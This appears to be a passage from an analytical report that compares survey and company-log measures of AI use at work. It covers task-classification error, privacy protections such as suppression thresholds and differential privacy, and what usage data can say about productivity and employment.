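To compare the answers with company logs, Bick and colleagues had to convert adoption rates into usage shares. The number of conversations about a task is proportional to its share of all work (*ω*) times its adoption rate (*a*) times the conversations each use takes (*n*). Dividing by the sum of the same product over every task gives the task's usage share:

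*c*ₜ = *ω*ₜ*a*ₜ*n*ₜ / Σ *ω*ₛ*a*ₛ*n*ₛ

The invented example below has two tasks with the same adoption rate.

| | Scheduling appointments | Debugging code | All other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| Adoption rate | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Conversations per use | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| Usage share | 7.8% | 23.4% | 68.8% |
| Share if each use counts once | 17.9% | 3.6% | 78.6% |

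Debugging has three times the usage share of scheduling, even though it's a fifth as common and people are no more likely to use AI for it. If each use is counted only once, scheduling has the larger share.

The RPS doesn't record how many conversations each use takes, so Bick and colleagues counted each use once, as in the last row. The survey and a log can therefore differ because of the number of conversations per use, who uses the product, or how the company labels conversations.

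Some evidence suggests that repeated conversations aren't the main problem, at least on Claude. When Handa and colleagues counted accounts instead of conversations for each task, the shares of broad occupation groups hardly changed. OpenAI's figures may be more sensitive to repeated use because OpenAI counts individual messages.

### Where the survey and the logs disagree

Across the 332 activities, the survey's shares correlate at 0.11 with OpenAI's, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. The companies' shares also differ from one another, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38.

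Use is much more concentrated in the logs than in the survey. The ten largest activities account for 46% of use in Anthropic's data, 53% in OpenAI's and 61% in Microsoft's, compared with 22% in the survey. The table shows the largest activity in each source.

| Activity | Workers in occupations with this activity | Adoption rate (RPS) | Share of use, RPS | Share of use, OpenAI | Share of use, Anthropic | Share of use, Microsoft |
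|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 2.4% | 45.1% | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Designing computer systems | 11.5% | 51.9% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Gathering information | 6.6% | 35.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Directing operations | 43.0% | 33.5% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Editing makes up 15.1% of OpenAI's data, but O*NET lists it as a task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Far more people edit text at work. For most jobs, O*NET treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents. A classifier without information about the user's job labels a request to improve a paragraph as editing.

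A conversation may be correctly labeled as editing but then credited to the wrong occupation when an analyst uses O*NET to make the match. O*NET lists editing for only a few occupations, so requests for edits from lawyers, teachers and sales staff raise the apparent AI use of those few.

The last two rows of the table have similar adoption rates but very different usage shares. The survey implies that people use AI about eight times as often for directing operations as for gathering information, mainly because directing operations is a much more common activity. In Microsoft's data, gathering information accounts for 23.2% of use and directing operations for less than 0.05%. Conversation counts alone could explain this difference only if gathering information took over 3,000 times as many conversations per use. Copilot's users may differ from other workers, but more likely, hardly anyone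 types a request that looks like "directing operations". A manager asks for a summary or an email, and the classifier labels the conversation based on that request.

A few such labels produce most of the disagreement. Editing alone accounts for half of the sum of squared differences between the survey's and OpenAI's shares. By the same measure, designing computer systems accounts for 61% of the disagreement with Anthropic, and gathering information for 63% of the disagreement with Microsoft. The logs understate more activities than they overstate, but each understated activity contributes less. Bick and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a few generic labels are applied to conversations from many different jobs.

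The headline figures understate how similar the sources are, because a few large shares dominate an ordinary correlation. Ranking the activities from most to least used gives correlations of 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and the logs, and 0.62 to 0.69 between the companies. Some of this agreement is trivial, since the list includes activities such as "Climb equipment or structures", which every source would put near the bottom.

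### What grouping the activities improves

O*NET combines its 332 intermediate activities into 37 broader ones, and those into nine. Grouping should help if the classifiers merely confuse similar activities.

| Correlation between | 332 activities | 37 activities | 9 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| RPS and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| RPS and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
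| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Agreement between the survey and the logs of OpenAI and Anthropic improves a lot with 37 categories, but barely improves further with nine. Even then, a correlation of 0.58 means one source accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. With nine categories, a single large group can also change the result considerably.

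Microsoft's data still differ greatly from all the other sources, so confusion between similar activities can't be the main reason for the difference. Microsoft's figures from the free Copilot include personal use, while the RPS figures cover only work.

The 0.94 figure for OpenAI and Anthropic overstates how similar usage of their products is. O*NET's codes put editing documents, the largest activity on ChatGPT, in the same one of the nine groups as designing computer systems, the largest activity on Claude. This hides the main difference between the two products.

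The nine groups can also separate work that belongs together. In its instructions, OpenAI classifies a request to fix a bug under an activity in a different group from designing computer systems. If two companies classify programming differently, their results will still differ after grouping. For the same reason, the 0.5% for designing systems in OpenAI's data doesn't show that people rarely use ChatGPT for software.

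### Checks that know the user's job

Two studies link people's chatbot conversations to the jobs they report. In the first, Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users and matched about 9,700 of them to their sessions from mid-May to early June 2026. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

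If managers had as many sessions as everyone else, and the 4% applies to the same people, then at most 17% of their sessions counted as management. This upper limit assumes no one else did any management tasks. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing, and many respondents said that AI lacks the judgement management needs. But a manager's budget summary is arguably part of managing, and a classifier could easily assign it to a financial analyst. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

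The match seems better for computer workers, who make up roughly 30% of respondents and account for a similar share of Claude use. The labels could still be wrong for individuals, because marketers labeled as computer workers for writing scripts could offset programmers labeled as something else for writing emails. Respondents aren't typical even of Claude users, since some users declined to answer and Anthropic excluded infrequent users. Women were only 12% of the linked sample.

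In the second, larger study, *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed over 800,000 work messages from US ChatGPT users who had given their department or role when they signed up for a business account. They sorted these users into eight fields, including engineering, law, marketing and sales. For each field, they used O*NET to list its usual activities and added any others with a very similar description. They then compared each message with the sender's field.

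Most work messages (61.5%) were classed as generic, meaning that the activity resembles work in most fields. Only 21.8% specifically matched the sender's own field, and 16.8% matched a different one. Among messages that weren't generic, 43.5% matched a field other than the sender's.

| Field | Share of non-generic messages that match another field |
|---|---|
| Customer experience | 77% |
| Design | 75% |
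| Human resources | 69% |
| Legal | 56% |
| Marketing | 53% |

Chin and Richmond suggest that AI is helping people take on work that once belonged to other occupations. This probably does happen in some cases, such as when a salesperson troubleshoots software instead of waiting for a technician. But the study has no figures from before AI, as they acknowledge, and O*NET's lists of each occupation's tasks can be narrow. Among marketers' messages that matched customer experience, 71% involved discussing goods or services with customers. Marketers have always written about products, so much of this work may not be new to them.

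The 61.5% also depends on how Chin and Richmond classified activities and which messages they excluded. They manually classed some activities as generic, including editing written materials, the same activity that inflates OpenAI's figures in the comparison with the RPS. They also excluded messages that matched fields outside the eight, such as health care, and this lowers the share of messages that cross into other fields.

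The choice of accounts could matter too. The roles come from business accounts, but the messages come from the same people's individual accounts. If people do their core work in the business account, the messages in their individual account will look less typical of their job.

### How far the survey can settle the matter

The RPS records each worker's occupation, but it is an imperfect standard for judging the logs because it lists at most ten activities per worker and misses AI use for anything else. Bick and colleagues checked whether this limit distorts the overall mix of work by comparing the mix in the RPS with O*NET's full lists, weighted by employment. The correlation was 0.88, so the limit probably explains little of the disagreement between the RPS and the logs.

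A more serious problem is that the survey's questions use O*NET's categories. If O*NET doesn't list editing as a task for lawyers, a lawyer who uses ChatGPT only to edit contracts can only tick drafting legal documents. The survey's 0.1% for editing therefore depends on how the survey was designed, as much as OpenAI's 15.1% depends on how its own study was designed. The survey is better for learning in which jobs people use AI, and the log for learning what they ask it to do.

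Workers also have to judge what counts as regular help with an activity. Someone who uses AI only to polish a weekly memo might tick "direct organizational operations", and that answer would count as much as one from a programmer who uses AI all day. Random error isn't the main problem, since adoption rates for individual activities correlate at 0.73 to 0.76 between survey waves, and Bick and colleagues pooled four waves.

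The data also cover different dates from the survey. Anthropic's figures come from a March 2025 release and Microsoft's from 2024, before the first of the four survey waves. OpenAI's come from a February 2026 release with data up to December 2025, which overlaps with the survey, yet its correlation is lower than Anthropic's, so old data alone can't explain the disagreement. Bick and colleagues also had to convert Anthropic's task figures into the 332 activities by dividing shared tasks equally, which adds some error to Anthropic's correlation of 0.34.

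### The level of detail to use

The 37 broader activities are about as detailed as O*NET categories can usefully be for describing what people do with a chatbot. They remove much of the confusion between similar labels but still separate editing from software design, which the nine groups combine.

Plain categories such as writing, programming and looking things up would suit the logs better than O*NET, because a classifier can usually recognise them without knowing the user's job. Bick and colleagues recommend this kind of scheme. Earlier waves of the RPS included questions about basic activities, and writing was the most common use of AI at work, in line with OpenAI's data.

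Usage shares for individual O*NET tasks are too unreliable to rank tasks by adoption. Occupation shares calculated from them are even less reliable, because they also require guessing the user's occupation. A forecaster who needs adoption by occupation should start with survey data, grouping occupations that have too few respondents, and use logs to see what those workers ask AI to do. Companies that know some users' jobs could improve on this by publishing what users do with AI, broken down by stated occupation, as OpenAI has begun to do for eight fields.

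## What privacy protection does to the published figures

Breaking usage down by occupation or place makes the data more informative, but it can also expose individuals. Figures on what radiologists in one small town ask ChatGPT could describe a single person. AI companies use four kinds of protection to prevent this, and each introduces a different error. In the table, a cell is one entry in a published table, such as the number of legal questions from Wyoming.

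| Protection | Error it introduces | Does a larger sample help? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing personal details and summarising text | Vague or wrong labels | No |
| Excluding people who opt out | Selection bias | No |
| Withholding small cells | Rare uses and small places disappear | Yes, but AI use then looks broader |
| Adding random noise | Random error, usually averaging zero | Yes |

### The rules at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

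Anthropic's researchers found it hard to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy because their system describes in words what people do. *Clio* sets out four layers of protection instead. Claude first summarises each conversation without private details. The system then drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Claude describes each remaining cluster, also without private details, and finally a model deletes any cluster whose description still contains some. Private details include anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 staff.

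*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum sizes for published figures. A cell, such as one task in one country, needs at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts. A cluster of similar requests, which Claude names, needs at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

For ATLAS, Google removes contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information. It summarises each conversation, then summarises each cluster of summaries, and discards any cluster with fewer than 10 users.

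OpenAI removes personal details, separates messages from accounts and has a model assign fixed labels. It pools rare work activities under "Other IWA" (intermediate work activity) and leaves out countries with too little data. Of the three companies, only OpenAI describes adding random noise.

### Lost context and missing people

Details that identify a person often also show what kind of work is being done. Suppose a nurse asks what a patient's blood test means for the next dose of a drug. If a filter removes the result and the diagnosis, the rest may look like a general question about medicines. Google's filters could therefore make health and finance work especially hard to recognise. A company could measure this effect by labelling the same conversations with and without the details.

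Anthropic tested its whole system on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. The system put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats are messier, and according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster's description. Around 10% of Claude chats cover several topics, but the system puts each in only one cluster. It also merges clusters too small to publish, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities.

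Excluding people who opt out also biases the figures if those people use the platform differently from everyone else. Suppose 30% of messages concern work, and opt-outs remove 20% of work messages but only 10% of the others. The measured work share is then 27.6%, and collecting more messages under the same rule won't change it. OpenAI excludes people who opt out of model training. The statistics on Claude Code that Anthropic gave outside researchers in 2026 included only consumers who had opted in. Appel and colleagues drop conversations that arrive through virtual private networks, which makes country figures more accurate but probably removes some of the most privacy-conscious users.

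### How withheld cells affect measures of breadth

A suppression threshold is the number of users or records below which a company withholds a figure. It affects small places most. Suppose people in two countries use Claude for the same 100 tasks, each equally often. If the sample has 50,000 conversations from the first country and 1,000 from the second, each task has 500 conversations in the first and 10 in the second. With a threshold of 15, Anthropic would publish figures for all 100 tasks in the first country and none in the second.

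Finer breakdowns leave out more places. For the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI ranked 144 countries by messages per person, but had a usable figure for the share of multimedia messages in 126 and complete age estimates for 111. Readers can therefore learn little about the smallest countries from a median across those 111.

Analysts can't always tell how much data was withheld for privacy. In Anthropic's *Data Documentation*, the label "not_classified" covers both conversations withheld for privacy and those the classifier couldn't place. Analysts can sometimes work out a withheld figure by subtraction. In an example from Anthropic, if 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration. Withholding a second figure would prevent this but lose more data.

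Thresholds also distort counts of "tasks with any use". On a hypothetical platform, each task's share of conversations is 10% divided by its rank, so the most common task accounts for 10%, the second for 5% and the third for 3.3%. The table shows how many of these tasks pass two kinds of threshold.

| Conversations sampled | At least 15 conversations | At least 0.02% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
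| 100,000 | 666 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,666 | 500 |

With a fixed minimum of 15, a sample ten times as large shows ten times as many tasks, even if usage hasn't changed. Setting the minimum as a share of the sample instead keeps the number of tasks the same.

Appel and colleagues ran into this problem when they enlarged their sample from 100,000 conversations to a million. They estimate productivity growth by adding up the time AI saves on every task that appears in the data. The smaller sample gave an estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations in the larger sample would have raised this to about 5 points, which they call "a mechanical increase". They chose a minimum share of 0.02% instead because it reproduced the earlier result. This keeps the two estimates consistent but doesn't show that 1.8 is right, since the choice of threshold alone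 can nearly triple the estimate.

Pooling more data may explain part of the rise in the share of occupations that Anthropic reports as having AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. Biologists have a similar problem when they count species, since a longer search finds more of them. They often compare sites using random subsamples of equal size, and AI companies could compare their releases the same way.

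ATLAS applies its 10-user minimum to clusters before it counts the users of each task. If 36 people use Gemini for a task but their conversations fall into four clusters of nine users, Google discards all four. The task then appears unused, even though it had more than the 25 users ATLAS requires. The clusters in ATLAS average only about 27 interactions, so this may happen often. Discarding these clusters makes the reported 21% coverage in the median occupation too low.

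Changing a threshold can also create a false trend. Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data it had prepared for outside researchers. They couldn't identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies. If it did the same in its usage index, the range of uses for Claude would appear to narrow.

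### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee, obtained by adding random noise, that published figures barely depend on any one person's data. Let *M* be the procedure that produces the figures, *D* and *D*′ two datasets that are identical except for one person's data, and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*,

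Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

This means that, apart from the small allowance δ, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it. The limit is 2.7 times when ε is 1 and 7.4 times when ε is 2. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

The simplest way to meet this standard for a count is the Laplace mechanism, for which δ is zero. The company works out the most that one person can change the count, Δ, then adds a random number *x* drawn from a distribution with density

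(1 / 2*b*) × e^(−|*x*| / *b*), where *b* = Δ / ε

The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2 × *b*. Removing one person moves the true count by at most Δ, so it changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^(Δ/*b*), which equals e^ε.

### What the noise does to small and large cells

Suppose a company lets each user contribute up to 20 messages and sets ε to 1. Then *b* is 20 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 messages, whatever the size of the cell.

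| True number of messages | Standard deviation of noise, relative to the count | Range containing 95% of published counts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 71% | −20 to 100 |
| 400 | 7% | 340 to 460 |
| 4,000 | 0.7% | 3,940 to 4,060 |
| 40,000 | 0.07% | 39,940 to 40,060 |

The noise is negligible in a cell of 40,000 messages, but in a cell of 40 it is large enough to give the published count a 7% chance of being negative.

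Month-to-month changes are noisier because each month's figure has its own error. The noise in a change has a standard deviation of 40 messages. If a cell grows from 40 to 60, the true increase is 50%, but the published figures have a 28% chance of showing a fall. If a cell grows by 1% from 40,000, the true increase of 400 is ten times the standard deviation.

Ratios of small counts can be biased even when the counts aren't. Suppose a town sends 40 messages about law and 40 about tax, so the true ratio of law to tax is 1. If noise raises the tax count by 28, the ratio falls to 0.6, but if noise lowers it by 28, the ratio rises to 3.3. The two errors in the count cancel, but the two ratios average almost 2 rather than 1. An analyst should therefore add up counts from several months or places before dividing.

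The limit of 20 messages per user also biases the figures, because it undercounts the subjects that heavy users write about. Suppose 10 programmers send 200 messages each about code, and 90 other people send 10 each about other subjects. Code makes up 69% of all messages, but only 18% if the company keeps just 20 from each programmer. The limited figure may describe users better, but it badly understates how much of the platform's use concerns code.

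### What OpenAI publishes about its noise

OpenAI publishes its privacy parameters but not the scale of the noise it adds. In the documentation for the first version of Signals, ε is 2 and δ is 1 divided by the number of messages sent in the period. OpenAI adds noise from a normal distribution to each count, then calculates the shares.

The guarantee applies to each message rather than each person, so OpenAI does not have to limit how many messages a user contributes. *Download data and methodology* says that the presence or absence of "any single individual" barely changes the results, but the guarantee is weaker than this implies. For someone who sent 20 messages, it corresponds to an ε of 40, which is effectively no guarantee. In practice, random sampling provides most of the protection, because 100,000 messages are drawn from billions each month and most users have none in the data.

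OpenAI sets the noise using the sensitivity, which is the most that one message can change all the published tables together. A message can appear in up to 21 sets of figures and has a weight of at most 1.5, so the sensitivity is 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87. The documentation's formula for the noise also depends on the fraction of messages sampled. OpenAI hasn't published that fraction, but at 2.5 billion messages a day it would be about 100,000 out of 75 billion, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 messages. Ignoring the protection that comes from sampling would raise it to about 22.

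Noise of 2.4 or 22 messages has little effect on a global figure. In a sample of 100,000, even 22 messages is only 0.02 percentage points, less than the 0.1 point to which OpenAI rounds its shares. The effect is much larger on a small state's figures for one topic. If the sample contains 300 messages from the state and 9 of them concern the topic, the share is 3% before noise is added. Noise of 2.4 messages moves that share by about 0.8 points, and noise of 22 messages moves it by about 7.

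Publishing more tables requires more noise to keep ε the same. OpenAI has added country breakdowns since the first version. If these doubled the number of sets a message can appear in, from 21 to 42, the noise would have to rise by 41%. A company should therefore publish the noise scale with every release, so analysts can calculate a margin of error.

### The dispute over the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its staff managed to identify people from its 2010 tables. In 2010 it had protected privacy mainly by swapping some households' records between areas. In a later experiment, its staff used the published tables to reconstruct every resident's age, sex, race and ethnicity, then matched these records to other databases. They correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

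*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2022) argued that most of the matches could have happened by chance. On a block where nearly everyone is white, for instance, a guess that a resident is white will usually be right. The Bureau responded by studying people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, for whom this kind of guess fails. On the blocks it could reconstruct perfectly, it inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. This answers the objection convincingly for those people, but the 52 million figure still overstates what an attacker would learn beyond guesswork.

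Local governments, tribal leaders and demographers worried about how the noise would affect figures for small populations. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues tested a trial version of the method on 2010 data in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021), and found that it tended to undercount precincts with a mix of races or political parties. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method, but a federal court refused to block it. The final data also contain absurd figures, such as 14 residents on a Chicago block that is entirely river.

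The Bureau replied that block figures had always contained errors and that users should combine blocks into larger areas, where the noise mostly cancels. It kept state populations exact. It also raised ε for the redistricting data from 12.2 in the trial to 19.61, which made the figures more accurate but weakened the formal guarantee. At that ε, a result can be over 300 million times as likely with a person's data as without it.

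Much of the bias came from the adjustments the Bureau made after adding the noise, to get whole numbers with no negatives and totals that added up. Suppose 1,000 blocks have no members of some group, and the Bureau adds the Laplace noise from the earlier example. About half the counts become negative, and the total stays near zero. If the Bureau replaces the negative counts with zero, the average count rises to 10 and the total to 10,000, although the true total is zero. To keep the state's population right, it then has to remove 10,000 people from blocks where the group does live. The Bureau used a different noise distribution and a more elaborate adjustment, but removing negative counts still shifted people from large cells to small or empty ones.

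Researchers asked for the noisy counts from before this adjustment, and the Bureau released them in 2023. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* that these counts were too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The adjusted figures were about as accurate as those from the old swapping method. So the adjustment reduced random error but added some bias. That trade-off suits someone who needs one block's population, but not someone who adds up many small cells.

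The same bias could affect a usage index. OpenAI defines its shares as lying between 0 and 1, so it has to raise or pool any negative counts. Pooling rare activities reduces the bias. Counting tasks with any use would be much more error-prone, because noise gives about half of all unused tasks a positive count, or about 5,000 out of 10,000. With the Laplace noise from the example, requiring at least 100 messages would reduce that to about 34, but would also exclude many tasks that people do bring to AI.

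### Privacy noise compared with selection bias

In national figures, selection bias is much larger than privacy noise. The table compares the typical error from each, in percentage points, for a platform that is 36% more likely to record people with the trait being measured than people without it, as in the earlier example of office workers. The privacy errors are based on the two estimates of OpenAI's noise.

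| Source of error | National share (true share 30%, 100,000 messages) | Small cell (true share 3%, 300 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Random sampling | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Privacy noise, standard deviation of 2.4 messages | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| Privacy noise, standard deviation of 22 messages | 0.02 | 7 |

Selection bias in the national figure is more than 300 times the larger estimate of the noise. Real imbalances can be even greater, as with computer workers on Claude.

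In the small cell, noise can matter as much as selection bias, or far more. Averaging 12 months of figures, each with fresh noise, would cut both the noise and the sampling error by a factor of about 3.5 but leave the selection bias unchanged. A forecaster using national figures can ignore the noise and focus on who is missing from the log. A forecaster who needs figures for a small state or a rare task should first combine months or places, and even then treat the result as describing only the platform's users.

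## Do usage measures explain employment, output and welfare?

Even a complete and perfectly classified log would record only what people do with AI, whereas forecasters want to know how AI affects output, jobs and people's lives. For output, the identity that Bick and colleagues derive shows what else a forecaster needs:

gain in output = *a* × Σ *c*ₜ*g*ₜ

The gain equals the share of work that AI assists, *a*, times the average productivity gain on that work. A log provides only the usage shares *c*ₜ, which are the weights in that average.

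### What the weights contribute

Suppose AI assists 20% of work and raises productivity in that work by 15% on average. The table shows what happens when either figure is half as large.

| Share of work assisted | Average gain on that work | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 0.75% |

A log could look the same in all four cases, although the largest gain is four times the smallest.

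The first row is a reasonable guess for the United States in 2026. Bick and colleagues publish the distribution of adoption rates across detailed tasks, and taking the midpoint of each ten-point band gives an average of about 20%. That probably overstates the share of working time, because a task counts in full if the worker regularly uses AI for any of it. The 15% is near the low end of what randomised trials have found. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) lists trials with time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and others in which AI slowed people down. A 14% saving lets someone do about 16% more in the same time.

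Errors in the weights matter less than errors in the other two inputs. Suppose AI assists 20% of all work, and that half of this assisted work is letter-writing, where the gain is 10%, and half is debugging, where it is 20%. If debugging takes nine times as many conversations as letter-writing, it gets a weight of 90% in the log. This raises the estimated average gain from 15% to 19%, and the estimated gain in output from 3% to 3.8%. Whatever the weights, the average gain must lie between 10% and 20%, so the output estimate must lie between 2% and 4%. A forecaster who mistook the RPS's 45% of workers for the share of work assisted would get 6.75%.

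### How Anthropic gets from conversations to growth

In the 2025 study, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic estimate the gains *g* from the text of logged conversations and make an assumption about adoption.

Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate, for each of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work without AI and how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude. On average, Claude estimated that the work would take about 90 minutes without AI and that using Claude saved about 80% of the time. Tamkin and McCrory took the median estimates for each O*NET task and assigned a gain of zero to tasks that didn't appear in the sample. They also had Claude estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time among tasks (it estimated that programmers spend 23% of theirs writing and maintaining code), and they weighted each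 occupation by its share of US wages.

This method weights each task by the working time and wages it represents, so the number of Claude conversations about a task affects only whether it passes the minimum for inclusion. That minimum has a large effect, though. Anthropic found that a bigger sample, which lets more tasks pass the minimum, would have raised the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 percentage points a year.

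If the whole US economy adopts AI within ten years, the method implies that labour productivity will grow by an extra 1.8% a year, which would double its growth rate since 2019. Software developers account for 19% of the gain. Restaurants, construction and retail contribute little, mostly because few of their tasks appear in the data.

The method of adding up tasks matters a great deal when speedups are large. An 80% time saving makes a task five times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 11% of a person's work by this much, which is roughly what the 1.8% implies if every task in the sample saves 80%. If the person keeps the same hours on each task, and extra output from one task fully makes up for a lack of another, total output rises by 44%. If the job requires all the tasks in fixed proportions, 11 hours in every 100 shrink to 2.2, and output rises by only 10%. Anthropic's formula averages the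 logarithms of the speedups, which gives 19%. The method hardly matters when gains are small. In the earlier example of 20% of work and a 15% gain, the three methods would give 3.0%, 2.7% and 2.8%.

In its January report, Anthropic (2026) tested this choice by varying the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It also reduced the gains to account for tasks Claude fails at.

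| Assumption | Extra growth a year, from chat data (points) | From API data |
|---|---|---|
| Original method (elasticity of 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gains multiplied by success rates | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tasks substitute poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both adjustments | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tasks substitute easily (elasticity of 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The logs contain no information about which elasticity is right. A teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same time in the classroom, which suggests a low elasticity, at least until schools reorganise the job.

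### Failed attempts, checking and other omissions

Multiplying the gain by the success rate ignores the time spent on failed attempts. Suppose three tasks each take an hour without AI and 12 minutes with it, and Claude fails at one of them. The user spends 24 minutes on the two successes and 72 on the failure, because they lose 12 minutes and then do the task without AI. The total is 96 minutes instead of 180, a saving of 47%, whereas multiplying the 80% saving on a successful task by the two-thirds success rate gives 53%. If the user also spends ten minutes checking each answer, the saving falls to 30%.

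Tamkin and McCrory instruct Claude to allow for time spent reviewing answers and using them elsewhere. But Claude can't observe what happens after the conversation, and Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates leave out checking and later rework. Claude also rates its own success from the transcript. If a user copies a wrong formula into a spreadsheet and finds the error a week later, the conversation may well count as a success.

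Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks whose actual durations were known. The rank correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers themselves, so Claude did nearly as well despite seeing only each task's title and description. The test covered only software tasks done without AI. Nobody has validated the second estimate, of time spent with Claude, which is equally necessary for calculating the time saved.

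A correlation also can't reveal an error that affects every estimate in the same way. Suppose Claude estimates 90 minutes for tasks that take 45 without AI, and users finish them in 18 minutes with AI. The true time saving is 60% instead of 80%, and extra growth falls from 1.8% to about 1.0% a year. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate durations, though it thinks the effect is slight.

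Other omissions could make the estimate too low. Tamkin and McCrory hold AI's abilities fixed at their 2025 level for ten years, but the models people use now are much better. The estimate also leaves out gains from reorganising firms and from faster research. It could also be too high, because people probably bring Claude the cases where they expect it to help most, and because universal adoption is a strong assumption when no task in the RPS has reached 70%. If AI assisted only half of the relevant work after ten years, the 1.8% would become 0.9%.

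The resulting productivity forecasts differ widely. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.07 points a year to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Anthropic's equivalent figure is about 1.1 points, at least 15 times as much. Tamkin and McCrory modelled the Anthropic calculation on Acemoglu's, so most of the difference comes from the estimates of which tasks AI can help with and how much time it saves.

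### What payroll and register data show

Employment is easier to observe than productivity because payroll systems and tax authorities record who has a job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's payroll records. Humlum and Vestergaard link surveys of Danish workers to government registers. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) uses US job postings and the Current Population Survey.

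| Study | Data | Measure of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, to June 2026 | Exposure scores, then Claude logs | Young people's employment in exposed occupations 19% behind; no comparable gap for experienced workers |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, to December 2024 | Workers' reports of their own use and their employers' policies | No effect on earnings or hours; effects above 2% ruled out |
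| Hartley and colleagues | US job postings and household survey | Exposure scores | No significant effect on job openings or job losses |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms over time and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This amounts to a 19% fall in the most exposed groups relative to the other three, compared with 15% in July 2025. Most of the change came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before, which fits Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that fewer young people were starting such jobs.

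The total effect on employment is small because this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% overall.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by how much people use Claude for their tasks, relative to employment, they got nearly the same results as with exposure scores. But Anthropic's usage labels also let them separate automation from collaborative use, which exposure scores couldn't do. For the youngest workers, each standard deviation increase in automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower, while collaborative use showed no such decline. For workers aged 41 to 49, more collaborative use was associated with growth 2.4 percentage points higher. Later releases of Anthropic's data showed the same pattern.

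This is the best evidence so far that usage data can help explain employment, but it has weaknesses. The labels describe how people talk to Claude, and a user who hands over a task in one message may still be doing most of the job. The main results also use a data release from March 2025, more than two years after the employment trends began. If firms stopped hiring juniors for some other reason, the remaining staff might have started handing more work to Claude, and the correlation would look the same.

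Education is a bigger problem for the main result. In the firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could follow from 2018, young people's employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference was 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and working from home reduced it to 8 points, with a confidence interval from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point advantage. Graduates may have faced a weak job market for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may be better at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect.

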